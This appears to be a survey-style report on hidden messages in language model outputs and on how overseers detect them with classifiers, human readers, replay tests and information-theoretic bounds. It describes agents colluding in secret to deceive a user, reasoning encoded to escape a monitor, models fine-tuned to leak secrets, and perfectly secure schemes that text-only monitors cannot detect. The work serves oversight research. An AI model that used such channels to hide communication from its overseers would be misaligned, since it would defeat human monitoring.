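# Detecting hidden messages in language model outputs: human reviewers, monitor models and statistical tests

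## Hidden messages, overseers and what it means to detect one

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, so that an observer does not know a message is there. Cryptography, by contrast, scrambles the content of a message but leaves the scrambled text in plain view, where a censor can block it. People have hidden messages in letters, photographs, audio and video. A language model could do the same in fluent text on almost any subject, by choosing words that also carry a message for a reader who knows the code.

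Steganalysis, the counterpart to steganography, means deciding whether a text carries a hidden message, with or without decoding it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 for detecting them. It finds that most of the hiding methods that generate new text can run on today's large language models, while most of the detection methods do not yet use such models. This gap matters because much of the oversight of language models consists of reading what they write.

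### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, described the problem with a story. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will pass on their letters only if he can read every word, and he may alter or forge letters. The prisoners agree because they have no other way to communicate. They have to write letters that satisfy the warden and still carry the plan.

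The story came from a problem in arms control. A country that hosts monitoring equipment under a nuclear test ban wants to read everything the equipment transmits, and the people receiving the data want to be sure that the host has not forged it. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explained how such an arrangement can leak information. In his simplest example, every message has two valid encrypted forms, and both decrypt to the same harmless text under the host's key. The sender uses one form to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host finds nothing hidden in the decrypted text because the extra bit lies in the choice between two forms that look equivalent to him. Simmons also showed that detecting such a channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

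For language models the story needs a new cast. The sender is a model. The receiver may be a person or another model, and the warden becomes an overseer: whoever checks the outputs, whether a person, a model or a statistical test. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, draw the scene with two AI agents that post on a message board they share with a human user. The overseer sees harmless posts, and the posts carry the agents' plan to deceive the user. (Researchers call hidden coordination of this kind secret collusion.)

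The sender and receiver can also be the same model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer may read that reasoning for signs of trouble. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) treats this reasoning as a message from the model to itself. The reasoning is encoded if it helps the model in a way that a monitor cannot read.

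Some terms come from the older field. Cover text is ordinary text with no hidden message, and stegotext is text that contains one. The hidden message is called the payload, and its size is usually measured in bits. The cover distribution is the set of probabilities with which ordinary texts occur in a given setting, such as a weather bot's replies about the weather. The sender and receiver share something that the overseer lacks, such as a secret key or a private convention. Without it, the receiver would be no better able to recover the message than the overseer.

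### What different encodings leave behind

The crudest encodings hide a message in extra spaces, odd punctuation, unusual layout or invisible characters rather than in the words. A person reading the page may not notice them, but a short program that lists the characters finds them immediately.

Other encodings put a pattern into the letters or the choice of words. For example, the first letters of the sentences in this note about a garden spell RAIN: "Rosa watered the beans this morning. All the tomatoes look healthy. I moved the pots under the awning. Nothing else needs doing." Four letters can carry at most about 19 bits, and the note reads normally to anyone who does not check the initials. A writer can also hide a message by swapping words for synonyms according to a private list. Both methods depend on the exact wording, so a rewrite that opens with "The beans got their water" would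 destroy the pattern in this note.

A subtler trace appears only in how often values occur. In *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, Provos and Honeyman (2001) hid the first chapter of Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, about 14,700 bits after compression, in an 800-by-600 photograph. The original and altered pictures look the same, but the counts of the numbers that encode the image change visibly. This happens because encrypted data holds as many ones as zeros. If a picture contains more 2s than 3s, overwriting the last binary digit with encrypted data turns more 2s into 3s than 3s into 2s, and the two counts move closer together. A statistical test can look for counts that are too close.

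A message can also be hidden in text from a language model. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software draws a token according to those probabilities. An encoder uses the hidden message to influence the draw. The model might well have written each word anyway, so no sentence need look strange, but over enough text some words may appear more or less often than the probabilities predict. Perfectly secure schemes avoid even this trace because they leave the probabilities exactly as they were.

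Agreed codewords are a different way to hide a message. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to keep track of a series of coin flips while writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Those words stick out in a text about coins but would not in one about the night sky. A codeword may also survive a rewrite that leaves nouns unchanged.

Finally, a hidden message can be carried by the choice of what to say. Two agents might agree that a remark about traffic means yes and a remark about lunch means no. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, distinguishes codes carried by a message's wording from codes carried by its meaning. A faithful paraphrase removes the first kind but preserves the second, since a reworded remark about lunch is still about lunch. A code carried by meaning therefore leaves no trace in the text alone,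 only a correlation between what the sender mentions and something outside the text, such as a fact that only the sender knew or the receiver's next step.

### What the overseer has to work with

An overseer with a single text can look for odd characters, visible patterns and words out of place. To detect shifts in frequency, it needs more text and must know what frequencies are normal. Provos and Honeyman could estimate the expected counts for a photograph from the suspect picture itself, but this method doesn't carry over to written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting a reference set of innocent reasoning is circular, because the overseer must already know which reasoning is innocent, which is what it is trying to find out. A reference set from another model helps little, since the normal style of reasoning differs a good deal between models and training methods.

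Reading more messages does not always help either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents may coordinate in ways that look the same as benign interaction even to an overseer who sees every message. That overseer would need a different sort of evidence.

One source of evidence is the receiver's behaviour. When a wartime censor in the United States changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, the recipient wired back to ask which it was. The censor then knew that the exact word mattered to somebody, though he had not decoded anything. With AI agents, the overseer can run this kind of trial on purpose. In Denamganaï's set-up, the overseer logs every prompt the receiver gets, edits the sender's message, and replays the prompt to a fresh copy of the receiver's model. The overseer must be able to intercept and replay the message and observe the response safely, without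 real purchases or deletions, but does not need access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anwar and colleagues add that the effect must appear within the test. The test would therefore miss an instruction to do something next month.

The deepest level of access is to the model's internals. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an overseer who sees only the channels between agents from one who also sees each agent's internal state and can simulate the agent. Either may be passive and only observe, or active and insert messages or alter the agents' states. A company that runs its own model can have all of this access, while a customer who rents the model over the internet usually gets little beyond the text.

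### Suspicion, proof, decoding and use

For an overseer, detecting a hidden message can mean suspecting a text, proving that a message exists, decoding it, or showing that someone acted on it. A detector that does one of these may be useless for the others.

After newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites, Provos and Honeyman downloaded two million images from eBay and ran a statistical test to pick out likely carriers. Because a flagged image did not necessarily contain a message, they tried to decode the flagged images with a dictionary attack, which runs through long lists of likely passwords. They found no hidden messages. This is good evidence that the images held no messages from careless users of the common hiding programs. It is weaker evidence about careful users, whose passwords would be in no dictionary and whose programs might escape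 the test altogether, as the newest version of OutGuess already did.

A language model's output can easily look suspicious without containing a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a stretch of reasoning by OpenAI's model o3 full of strange word choices, and they cannot tell whether it is encoded reasoning or a harmless by-product of training. Stegotext, which does contain a hidden message, may look perfectly normal.

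Decoding a hidden message looks like the strongest evidence that one exists, but the result can be a coincidence. If all letters were equally likely, the first letters of four sentences would spell RAIN by chance about once in 457,000 tries. But an overseer who also checks last letters, every second word and a few thousand possible target words will quite often find "messages" in innocent text. A decoded message counts as proof if the overseer chose the decoding rule beforehand, or if the message is too long and too specific to be luck.

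Showing that a receiver uses a hidden message doesn't require decoding it. It is also the only result that gives evidence about the receiver, since a sender can hide a message that nobody reads. Anwar and colleagues compare how much a text helps a model that knows the code with how much it helps one that doesn't. A difference is evidence that the text contains something only the model with the code can use, whether or not anyone used it. Denamganaï's replay tests whether the actual partner changes its action when the wording changes, and whether an outsider in the same position does too.

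The main families of detector line up as follows.

| Detector | What the overseer needs | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test or trained classifier | Usually many texts, including trusted cover texts | Suspicion |
| Human reader | The text | Suspicion, and decoding if the reader spots the pattern |
| Monitor model | The text, often with its context | Suspicion, sometimes decoding |
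| Comparison of an informed and an uninformed model | A text that one can replay to both | That a message exists |
| Paraphrase test on reasoning | Original and reworded text, and a model to try them on | That the wording carries something useful |
| Replay with partner and outsider | Logged prompts and a copy of the receiver's model | That the receiver acted on the wording |
| Activation probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations) | The model's internals | Suspicion |

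### Counting hits and false alarms

Two numbers describe a detector that gives a yes-or-no result. The detection rate is the share of stegotexts it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of cover texts it flags. Both are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every text has a detection rate of 100%.

Most detectors produce a score, and the overseer chooses a threshold above which to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more stegotexts but also flags more cover texts. The receiver operating characteristic is the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that the detector scores a random stegotext above a random cover text. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

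Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 carries a hidden message, and that a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 10,000 outputs, the detector catches 0.9 hidden messages on average and wrongly flags about 100 of the other 9,999 outputs. The overseer therefore gets roughly 101 alarms, of which fewer than one is real on average.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analyzed the same problem in software that detects break-ins on computer networks. People tend to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson expected security officers who see mostly false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm. In the example above, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are real only from 0.9% to 1%. For half the alarms to be real,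 the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

Few experiments can establish a rate that low. Provos and Honeyman tried their test on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera and got no false alarms, but by the usual rule of thumb the true rate could still be as high as 0.2%. LinuxSecurity's *Investigation of USENET Images for Steganography Detection Techniques* reports that a later scan of a million pictures from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, flagged about 20,000 (2%) as suspicious. A more plausible explanation than so many Usenet users hiding messages is that the false-alarm rate measured on one camera's photographs did not hold for other pictures.

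A detector can have a high AUROC and still have the same weakness. A detector that scores 5% of cover texts above every stegotext and the other 95% below every stegotext has an AUROC of 0.95. Yet any threshold low enough to catch one stegotext also flags that 5% of cover texts. If 1 in 10,000 texts carries a hidden message, that produces about 500 false alarms for each hidden message.

The natural remedy is a second check on whatever the first one flags. Provos and Honeyman worked this way, and Anwar and colleagues suggest statistical screening that needs few resources, followed by their more demanding comparison. If the 101 flagged outputs go through a second detector with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about one false alarm and 0.81 of a message remain on average, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real.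 Independence is hard to achieve because two detectors that look for the same oddities in the same words will tend to flag the same innocent texts. This is a good reason to base the second check on another level of access, such as the receiver's behaviour.

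## Statistical classifiers and the schemes they cannot separate from ordinary text

An overseer with too much text to read can have a program score each piece. In research on hidden messages in text, this program is nearly always a trained classifier. Researchers train the classifier on labeled cover texts and stegotexts until the stegotexts tend to score higher. It then flags any new text whose score reaches a threshold. In the standard problem, as Yan and colleagues describe it, the overseer has a single text and no clean version to compare it with.

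Most experiments use equal numbers of cover texts and stegotexts and report accuracy, the share of texts classified correctly. Guessing gives 50%. A classifier with 90% accuracy can have a false-positive rate of 10%, which is far too high when hidden messages are rare.

### From word counts to language models

The earliest detectors used statistics that people chose in advance, such as the frequencies of synonyms. Around 2019, they were replaced by neural networks, which learn their own features from the labelled examples. Two detectors from that year, FCN and TS-RNN, remain standard points of comparison. FCN turns words into lists of numbers and uses a single-layer network to look for correlations between them. TS-RNN is based on the observation that a hidden message distorts the probability of each word given the words before it. It reads the sentence forwards and backwards with a recurrent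 network, which passes a running summary from each word to the next.

Later detectors build on BERT, a Google language model that had already learned how words are used in context from a large amount of unlabelled text. Researchers leave BERT unchanged or adjust it slightly, and train a small classifier on its internal representations. Much of the recent work that Yan and colleagues review uses BERT. Only five of the 60 detectors they cover use a large language model, and the earliest of those dates from 2024.

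Researchers mostly test new hiding methods against five detectors from 2019 and 2020, including FCN and TS-RNN. A claim that a method resists steganalysis therefore often means that it evaded small networks that are several years old.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* how much difference a larger model makes. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama and Bloomz, each with about 7 billion parameters, to classify texts as steganographic or not. They froze the models' own parameters and trained only a small add-on, less than 0.1% of the total size. To generate the stegotexts, they trained copies of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, on film reviews, news and tweets, and used them with three different encodings. The cover texts were real sentences from the same sources. Each combination of topic and encoding had 10,000 sentences of each kind, and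 the researchers kept a fifth of them for the final test.

The fine-tuned Llama beat all seven older detectors on all nine combinations. Its accuracy on film reviews was 89% to 91%, compared with 73% to 82% for the best older detector for each encoding. On news its accuracy was 88% to 90%, compared with 71% to 79%, and on tweets it was 78% to 82%, compared with 67% to 72%.

The older detectors did best on the encoding based on Huffman coding, which makes text too predictable. The Huffman stegotexts had an average perplexity of 119, compared with 254 for real sentences from film reviews. Perplexity is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. The other two encodings, arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG), follow the model's probabilities more closely, and their stegotexts averaged 262 and 256. Simple statistics give a detector little help in telling these texts from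 real ones, and Llama's lead was largest on these two encodings.

Llama's success depended on fine-tuning with the training examples. Without it, Llama scored between 49% and 54%, close to chance. ChatGPT, with 32 labelled examples in its prompt, scored between 49% and 70%. Accuracy also rose with sentence length, from below 80% on sentences of fewer than 10 tokens to at least 90% on those of more than 20, and the detectors made no errors on sentences of more than 70. This helps explain the poor results on tweets, which averaged about 10 tokens.

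Several newer detectors follow the same approach. Tang and colleagues (2025) designed one for well-concealed stegotexts from large models, and Wang and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with a database of commonsense facts to catch statements that make no sense. It is hard to tell whether these beat the 2024 detectors, because Yan and colleagues took results as the original researchers reported them and say the field still lacks a common benchmark. Most of the 60 detectors were tested on the same old datasets, with 46 tried on one set of tweets and 43 on one set of film reviews.

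### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

An overseer rarely knows which encoding a sender will use or what the text will be about, so Bai and colleagues trained a general detector. The training data were 10,000 film-review stegotexts made with arithmetic coding, 5,000 tweet stegotexts made with Huffman coding, and equal numbers of real sentences from the two sources. The table compares the detector's accuracy with that of Llama detectors trained on exactly the kind of text they were tested on.

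| Test texts | Encoding | In the general detector's training? | Specialised detector | General detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Arithmetic | Yes | 89.4% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews | Huffman | No | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | ADG | No | 89.2% | 92.3% |
| News | Arithmetic | No | 87.6% | 81.0% |
| News | Huffman | No | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| News | ADG | No | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Tweets | Arithmetic | No | 79.3% | 77.7% |
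| Tweets | Huffman | Yes | 82.4% | 80.1% |
| Tweets | ADG | No | 78.4% | 78.5% |

The general detector's score fell only a little on a new encoding when the topic was familiar. It fell more on a new topic, dropping between 6 and 13 percentage points on news, which was absent from its training. On news text produced with Huffman coding, it scored slightly below the best older detector trained on that text, which had reached 79.3%.

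The scores on film reviews may be too good, because some test sentences may also have been in the training data. Bai and colleagues describe collections of 10,000 real sentences and 10,000 GPT-2 stegotexts, and the general detector's training used 10,000 of each. The news results do not have this problem.

The false-positive rate varied even more than the accuracy. It was 3.3% on the second collection of film reviews, 5.3% on the first, 12.4% on news, 21.7% on tweets and 22.5% on the Commonsense collection. An overseer who measured the rate on film reviews and then tested the Commonsense sentences would get four to seven times as many false alarms as expected.

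The reported tests vary the encoding and the topic but not the generating model. A change of model may matter most in practice, since current models write very differently from GPT-2.

### More bits, more alarms

In all these experiments people wrote the cover texts, so a detector could succeed partly by recognising machine-written prose. That doesn't help an overseer who already knows that a model wrote everything. *OD-Stega* (Huang, Just and colleagues, 2024) used the harder test, in which the cover texts came from the same kind of model as the stegotexts.

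This hiding method lets the sender give up some secrecy to hide more bits. A word can carry more bits when the model has many plausible choices for it. A choice among four equally likely words can carry 2 bits, while a word that is almost certain can carry almost nothing. The method evens out the model's probabilities, which increases capacity but also makes unlikely words appear more often. A parameter, C, controls how much the probabilities are evened out, and at C = 0 they are unchanged.

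The researchers generated 25-token texts with Llama 2 and trained three detectors on a mixture of ordinary output and stegotexts at ten values of C. The detectors were FCN, SESY (which is based on BERT), and a version of Bai and colleagues' detector rebuilt on a newer Llama model. They tested each detector on 300 stegotexts per value of C.

The sender could fit about 20% more bits into a text at C = 0.01, and up to 55% more at C = 0.05. Below C = 0.01, in the main version of the method, all three detectors misclassified more than half of the stegotexts as ordinary text. Above C = 0.05, SESY and the Llama detector exceeded 70% accuracy, but FCN had difficulty reaching that level even at C = 0.1. The detectors did better throughout when retrained on texts of 100 tokens, because small deviations accumulate over a longer text.

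GPT-4, with no training for the task, showed the same trend. The researchers told it to judge as a person would whether a human had written each text, and it passed fewer texts as the number of hidden bits rose. It was answering a question about style, though, since a model had written every text. One sample at C = 0.05 begins with misspelled nonsense in capital letters, and anybody would find it odd. Another at the same value describes 3D printers that melt plastic resin, and both FCN and SESY passed it. (Ratings by human readers are the subject of the next section.)

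These results are also hard to interpret as detection of messages. Huang and colleagues proved that, under their main constraint, the best way to make room for more bits is to raise the model's temperature, an ordinary setting that makes output more varied. The stegotexts therefore resemble clean text from the same model at a higher temperature, except that the temperature changes from word to word. A detector trained on clean text at the normal setting could well flag a harmless creative-writing tool that uses a high temperature.

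### How much a text can give away

The number of bits is only an indirect guide to the risk of detection. What matters is how far the probabilities of stegotexts differ from those of cover texts. In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed measuring this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P(x) be the probability of text x as a cover text and Q(x) its probability as a stegotext. The divergence is

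D = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. D is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same, and in that case the scheme is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense.

The divergence limits every test that looks only at the text, including tests nobody has invented yet. Any such test ends with a flag or no flag. Let a be its false-positive rate and b its detection rate. Reducing a whole text to a flag can only lose information, so the divergence between the two flag rates cannot exceed the divergence between the texts:

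a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) ) ≤ D.

The left side is never smaller than 2(b − a)². It follows that

b − a ≤ √(D/2).

This is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. The difference b − a is the detector's advantage over guessing. If D is 0.02 nats, the advantage on one text is at most √0.01, or 0.10. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% could then catch at most 11% of stegotexts.

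The protection weakens as the sender writes more. The divergences of independent texts add up, so 100 texts at 0.02 nats each total 2 nats. The bound on the detector's advantage is then √1 = 1, which allows even perfect detection. To keep the bound at 0.10 over all 100 texts, the sender would have to cut the divergence per text to 0.0002 nats.

An overseer may be unable to detect the sender even when the bound does not rule out detection, but in some simple cases the overseer can do as well as the bound allows. Suppose a certain word appears in 40% of cover texts and 50% of stegotexts, and nothing else differs. The divergence is 0.02 nats, and an overseer who flags every text containing the word has an advantage of 0.10, the most the bound allows.

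Suppose the overseer has 100 texts from one sender and flags the sender if the word appears in at least 45 of them. This test catches about 86% of senders who hide messages and wrongly flags about 18% of those who don't. With 1,000 texts and a threshold of 450, the test catches about 99.9% and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1%. The overseer must know which word to count and how often it normally appears. A shift in topic could also change the word's normal frequency by more than the hidden message does.

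Divergence also adds up across the tokens within a text. Many programs that run language models never pick the least likely words, and Huang and colleagues excluded those that together made up 2.5% of the probability. If the cover texts had no such cut-off, this alone would add 0.025 nats per token, or 0.63 over 25 tokens, and the bound would allow an advantage of up to 0.56. (This is the divergence from stegotexts to cover texts, but the bound holds in either direction.) If the ordinary software makes the same cut, this difference is zero, so the sender's safety depends on matching settings unrelated to the message.

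The bound also gives the minimum divergence needed for a given accuracy. The fine-tuned Llama's 89.4% accuracy on film reviews with arithmetic coding is an advantage of 0.79, which requires a divergence of at least 1.2 nats per sentence. Arithmetic coding changes a model's probabilities very little, so most of this divergence must come from the difference between GPT-2's writing and people's.

### Schemes with nothing to find

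If the divergence is exactly zero, the bound implies that every text-only test performs at chance, with a detection rate equal to its false-positive rate and an AUROC of 0.5. Testing more texts doesn't help, because the total divergence across them is also zero.

Such schemes are possible because an encrypted message looks like random numbers to anyone without the key. The sender can use it in place of the random numbers that normally select each word, and each word can keep its usual probability.

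Suppose the next word is "rain" with probability 1/2, "snow" with probability 1/4 and "fog" with probability 1/4. The software could write "rain" when the next encrypted bit is 0, and choose between "snow" and "fog" by a coin toss when it is 1. Encrypted bits are 0 half the time, so "rain" still appears half the time, and "snow" and "fog" a quarter of the time each. Someone who knows the rule and the key learns one bit, but the text looks ordinary to everyone else.

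Mathematicians call a pairing of this kind a coupling. It links two random quantities, here the encrypted bits and the words, without changing the probabilities of either. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues proved in 2023 that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. Their method looks for the minimum entropy coupling, the pairing with the least leftover randomness, so that the receiver can learn as much of the message as possible from the words.

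Discop, which Ding and colleagues published the same year, instead makes several copies of the model's probabilities, and the message determines which copy the software samples from. Every copy gives each word its original probability, so the choice leaves no statistical trace in the text. According to Yan and colleagues, successors such as SparSamp (2025) also preserve the probabilities exactly and mainly improve speed and capacity. ADG and Meteor, another well-known scheme, come close but do not preserve them exactly.

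A perfectly secret scheme can carry a usable payload without creating any statistical difference for the overseer's classifier to learn. Two of Huang and colleagues' samples at C = 0, the perfectly secret setting, hold 12 and 13 bytes in 25 tokens, or about 4 bits per token. A sample with strong distortion (C = 0.1) holds 23 bytes, so perfect secrecy reduces the sender's capacity by perhaps half.

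The guarantee holds only if the sender and receiver share a secret and the encryption is secure, since in practice the "random" bits look random only to an overseer with limited computing power. Cryptographers therefore also use a weaker definition of security, which requires only that no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing.

The sender also needs access to the model's probabilities for each token and control over how the software samples from them. In most schemes, the receiver must run the same model on the same prompt. A model answering through an ordinary chat interface cannot control its own sampling this way, so the more direct threat is a person or program that runs the model, or an agent that can run a second model as a tool.

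Finally, model-written text has to be normal in the setting. Zero divergence is measured from what the model would have written anyway, and a person may write quite differently. Two seemingly contradictory results show how much this matters. Bai and colleagues' general detector had not been trained on Discop stegotexts, yet it caught 76% of them, for an overall accuracy of 85.4%. Huang and colleagues trained the same type of detector to tell C = 0 stegotexts from the model's ordinary output, and its accuracy was 49.8%. It flagged 248 of 500 stegotexts and 250 of 500 clean texts.

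The difference comes from the cover texts. Bai and colleagues compared Discop's output with sentences written by people, so their detector could succeed by recognising GPT-2's text. It would presumably have flagged GPT-2 output with no hidden message about as often. Such a detector is useful on a forum where only people should be posting, but not to a company checking its own chatbot.

Huang and colleagues' result is modest evidence on its own. They trained the detector on only 500 texts of each kind, and with 1,000 test texts, its true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 53%. The mathematics gives a stronger reason to expect detectors to do no better than guessing, and it also applies to detectors much more capable than today's. An overseer facing such a scheme needs evidence from outside the text, such as the receiver's behaviour.

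### Where the schemes fail in practice

A scheme that is undetectable in theory can still be awkward to use. The best-known problem is tokenisation mismatch. The sender chooses tokens, but the receiver gets text and must split it into tokens again. In Huang and colleagues' example, the sender's software writes "mountain" as two tokens, "mount" and "ain". The receiver's software reads it as a single token and recovers the wrong bits.

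With Llama 2, this error affected fewer than 2 of every 10,000 hidden bits, but a single error can spoil a message. Huang and colleagues had the sender check that each text decoded and, if it didn't, try again with a different random start. Fewer than 10 of 100 texts needed a second attempt.

This repair slightly weakens the secrecy, because some texts that the model would ordinarily produce never appear. If the sender discards 10% of texts, an overseer could in principle gain an advantage of up to 0.10 on a single text, but only by knowing exactly which texts are missing. Yan and colleagues describe a scheme, SyncPool, that avoids both the decoding errors and any change in the probabilities, but its capacity drops to zero when it has to work with the model's entire vocabulary.

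Other problems leave signs that an overseer can see. In many experiments the software stops writing as soon as the message is finished, so the text breaks off mid-sentence. If the sender and receiver always use the same prompt, every message has the same topic and style. If they change the prompt, they need another channel to agree on the new one, and an overseer might find that channel. When the model runs on a rented server, the same prompt can also give slightly different probabilities from one run to the next, so the receiver can't reliably retrace the sender's choices.

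An overseer can disrupt hidden messages without detecting them by lightly rewording every text. In the basic schemes, the receiver works out the probability of each word from the words before it, so changing one word can garble the rest of the message. Some newer schemes add error correction to survive such edits, but rewording would destroy most messages hidden without it. The overseer would not learn which texts had contained a message.

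## What human readers notice

Like the warden in Simmons's story, who read every letter himself, people still often read a chatbot's reply before passing it on, or a program before running it. They can't see characters that the screen doesn't display, which matters most in code review. But they understand the text, so they may notice a sentence that makes no sense. Researchers have seldom measured how often such a sentence makes a reader suspect a hidden message. When researchers involve people at all, they usually ask them to grade the writing.

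### Grading the writing

*Generative Text Steganography with Large Language Model* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) evaluates LLM-Stega, a method for hiding messages through the ordinary chat interface of GPT-4. Three researchers from outside the project, each with a bachelor's degree, rated texts for fluency, coherence and relevance on a five-point scale, without knowing which method had produced them. LLM-Stega scored higher than three older methods, and Wu and colleagues concluded that its texts are "less detectable". They give the scores only in a chart and do not state how many texts the raters read.

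Nobody asked the raters whether a text contained a message. The comparison also favoured LLM-Stega regardless of how well it hid messages, because the older methods ran mostly on a small network trained on news, which wrote much worse than GPT-4. One sample from the older methods begins "j d vance a man who tells us about the constitution stresses".

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same design to test Auto-Stega, a system in which language models search for and refine hiding strategies. The raters were five researchers with master's degrees. Auto-Stega's texts scored higher than those of three other methods, including LLM-Stega, and Zhou and colleagues called them "more imperceptible". Again, the raters graded only quality. The paper shows the scores only in a chart and doesn't give the number of texts.

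Fluency scores don't measure how often readers miss a hidden message. A reader can give a text full marks and still find it suspicious, for instance when polished prose appears on an account that normally posts slang. How closely generated text matches real text also depends on the setting. Zhou and colleagues report an average perplexity of 114 for real news items and 1,225 for real tweets, so ordinary tweets are very hard to predict. With large payloads, the perplexity of Auto-Stega's texts was within 1% of the real figure on news but 84% away from it on tweets. A rater who scores fluency has no reason to mark a text down for that mismatch.

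In both studies, raters scored a mix of stegotexts and cover texts, but the researchers analysed only the stegotext scores. Comparing these with the cover scores would have shown whether readers found the stegotexts any worse than ordinary text.

Other studies don't use human readers. *A Character-based Diffusion Embedding Algorithm for Enhancing the Generation Quality* (2025) defines perceptual imperceptibility as readability that makes hidden information hard for others to recognise, and measures it with automatic quality scores. *TI-StegoAlign* (2026) also uses automatic scores, for fluency and similarity to a reference text. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of a human judge. In *On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems*, Bihani and Rayz (2022) complained that the field lacked a standard evaluation, and it still seems to lack one.

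### Picking out a compromised model

In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) set reviewers a task closer to the overseer's. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 8B and Ministral 8B, to take a four-letter secret in the prompt and hide it in their answers. Three annotators, all employees of the research group, tried to identify the compromised models' answers. The clean answers also came from language models, so the annotators could not succeed just by recognising machine-written text.

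In the paired test, the annotators saw two answers to the same prompt and knew that one came from a compromised model. In the individual test, they judged one answer at a time. Half of these answers came from a compromised model, but the annotators were told that the share could be anything from 0% to 100%. By majority vote, they were right on 86% of pairs for Ministral and 91% for Llama. On individual answers, they were right on 80% for Ministral and 79% for Llama.

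Meier and colleagues write in their abstract that the models "can evade human detection", which is hard to reconcile with these results. They point out that the annotators knew some answers might be compromised, while an ordinary user would not. This is a fair point, but the study did not test how often unwarned readers would be fooled. Its results show that warned readers usually catch this particular encoding.

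The annotators mentioned odd spellings and unusual capital letters. These errors arise because the encoding restricts which words the model can use at each step. When the best word is unavailable, the model produces a similar but slightly wrong one. An encoding that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged would not produce such errors.

Length may also have helped the annotators, who might have done well by picking the shorter answer in each pair. The original Llama model wrote 235 tokens on average and the compromised versions about 146. For Ministral, the average fell from 176 to 98 or 70, depending on the type of fine-tuning. Meier and colleagues kept the training examples short to save computing time, and they do not mention matching the annotators' samples for length.

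The test also does not separate signs of a message from side effects of fine-tuning. The annotators had to identify a compromised model, and fine-tuning can make a model terser or clumsier even if its outputs contain no hidden message. A model fine-tuned on equally short answers without hidden messages would be a useful control.

The paired results, 86% and 91%, are roughly equivalent to AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.91, since AUROC also measures success on random pairs. Under the usual bell-curve model of such judgements, someone who is right on 80% of individual texts should be right on about 88% of pairs, so the annotators' lower accuracy on individual answers does not mean that they saw less in them.

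These results also come from majority votes among three readers. If the readers' mistakes were independent, a majority score of 80% would mean about 71% for one reader working alone. If they all made the same mistakes, one reader would also score 80%.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine the false-positive rate. With equal numbers of clean and compromised answers, 80% accuracy could mean that the annotators caught 60% of the compromised answers with no false alarms, or that they caught all of them and wrongly flagged 40% of the clean ones. If they made both kinds of mistake equally often, they would have caught 80% of the compromised answers and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 1 output in 10,000 carried a message, there would be about 2,500 false alarms for every message caught.

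### Natural to a person, unnatural to a test

A text with a hidden message can read well and still differ statistically from human writing. People often choose words to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as an unusual name or an unexpected comparison. Software that hides only a little information in each word can keep to the model's most likely words, which makes the text smooth but too predictable. To hide more, it has to use less likely words. This brings the overall frequencies closer to those of human writing, but some of the unlikely words appear where they make no sense.

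In *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) show this conflict in RNN-Stega, an older method that they trained on film reviews. They measured how far its output was from real reviews using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence that is also zero for identical distributions.

| Payload (bits per word) | Perplexity | Divergence from real reviews |
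|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | 10.2 | 0.303 |
| 2.68 | 12.8 | 0.268 |
| 3.35 | 17.0 | 0.227 |

As the payload grew, the text became harder to predict, which researchers commonly take as a sign of worse writing. But its statistics came closer to those of real reviews. Researchers call this conflict between perceptual and statistical imperceptibility the Psic effect.

Perplexity is only a rough guide to what a reader would think. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, real news had a perplexity of 186, and the closest stegotexts, made with arithmetic coding at a low payload, had a perplexity of 200. But the paper's sample of arithmetic-coding text opens with the garbled phrase "in the past few years of the past year".

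The conflict does not always occur. Lin and colleagues' own method uses Llama 2 and puts real reviews in the prompt as examples. When they raised its payload from 1.9 to 3.4 bits per word, the text became much less predictable (perplexity rose from 9 to 45) but no closer to real reviews (divergence barely changed, from 0.179 to 0.186).

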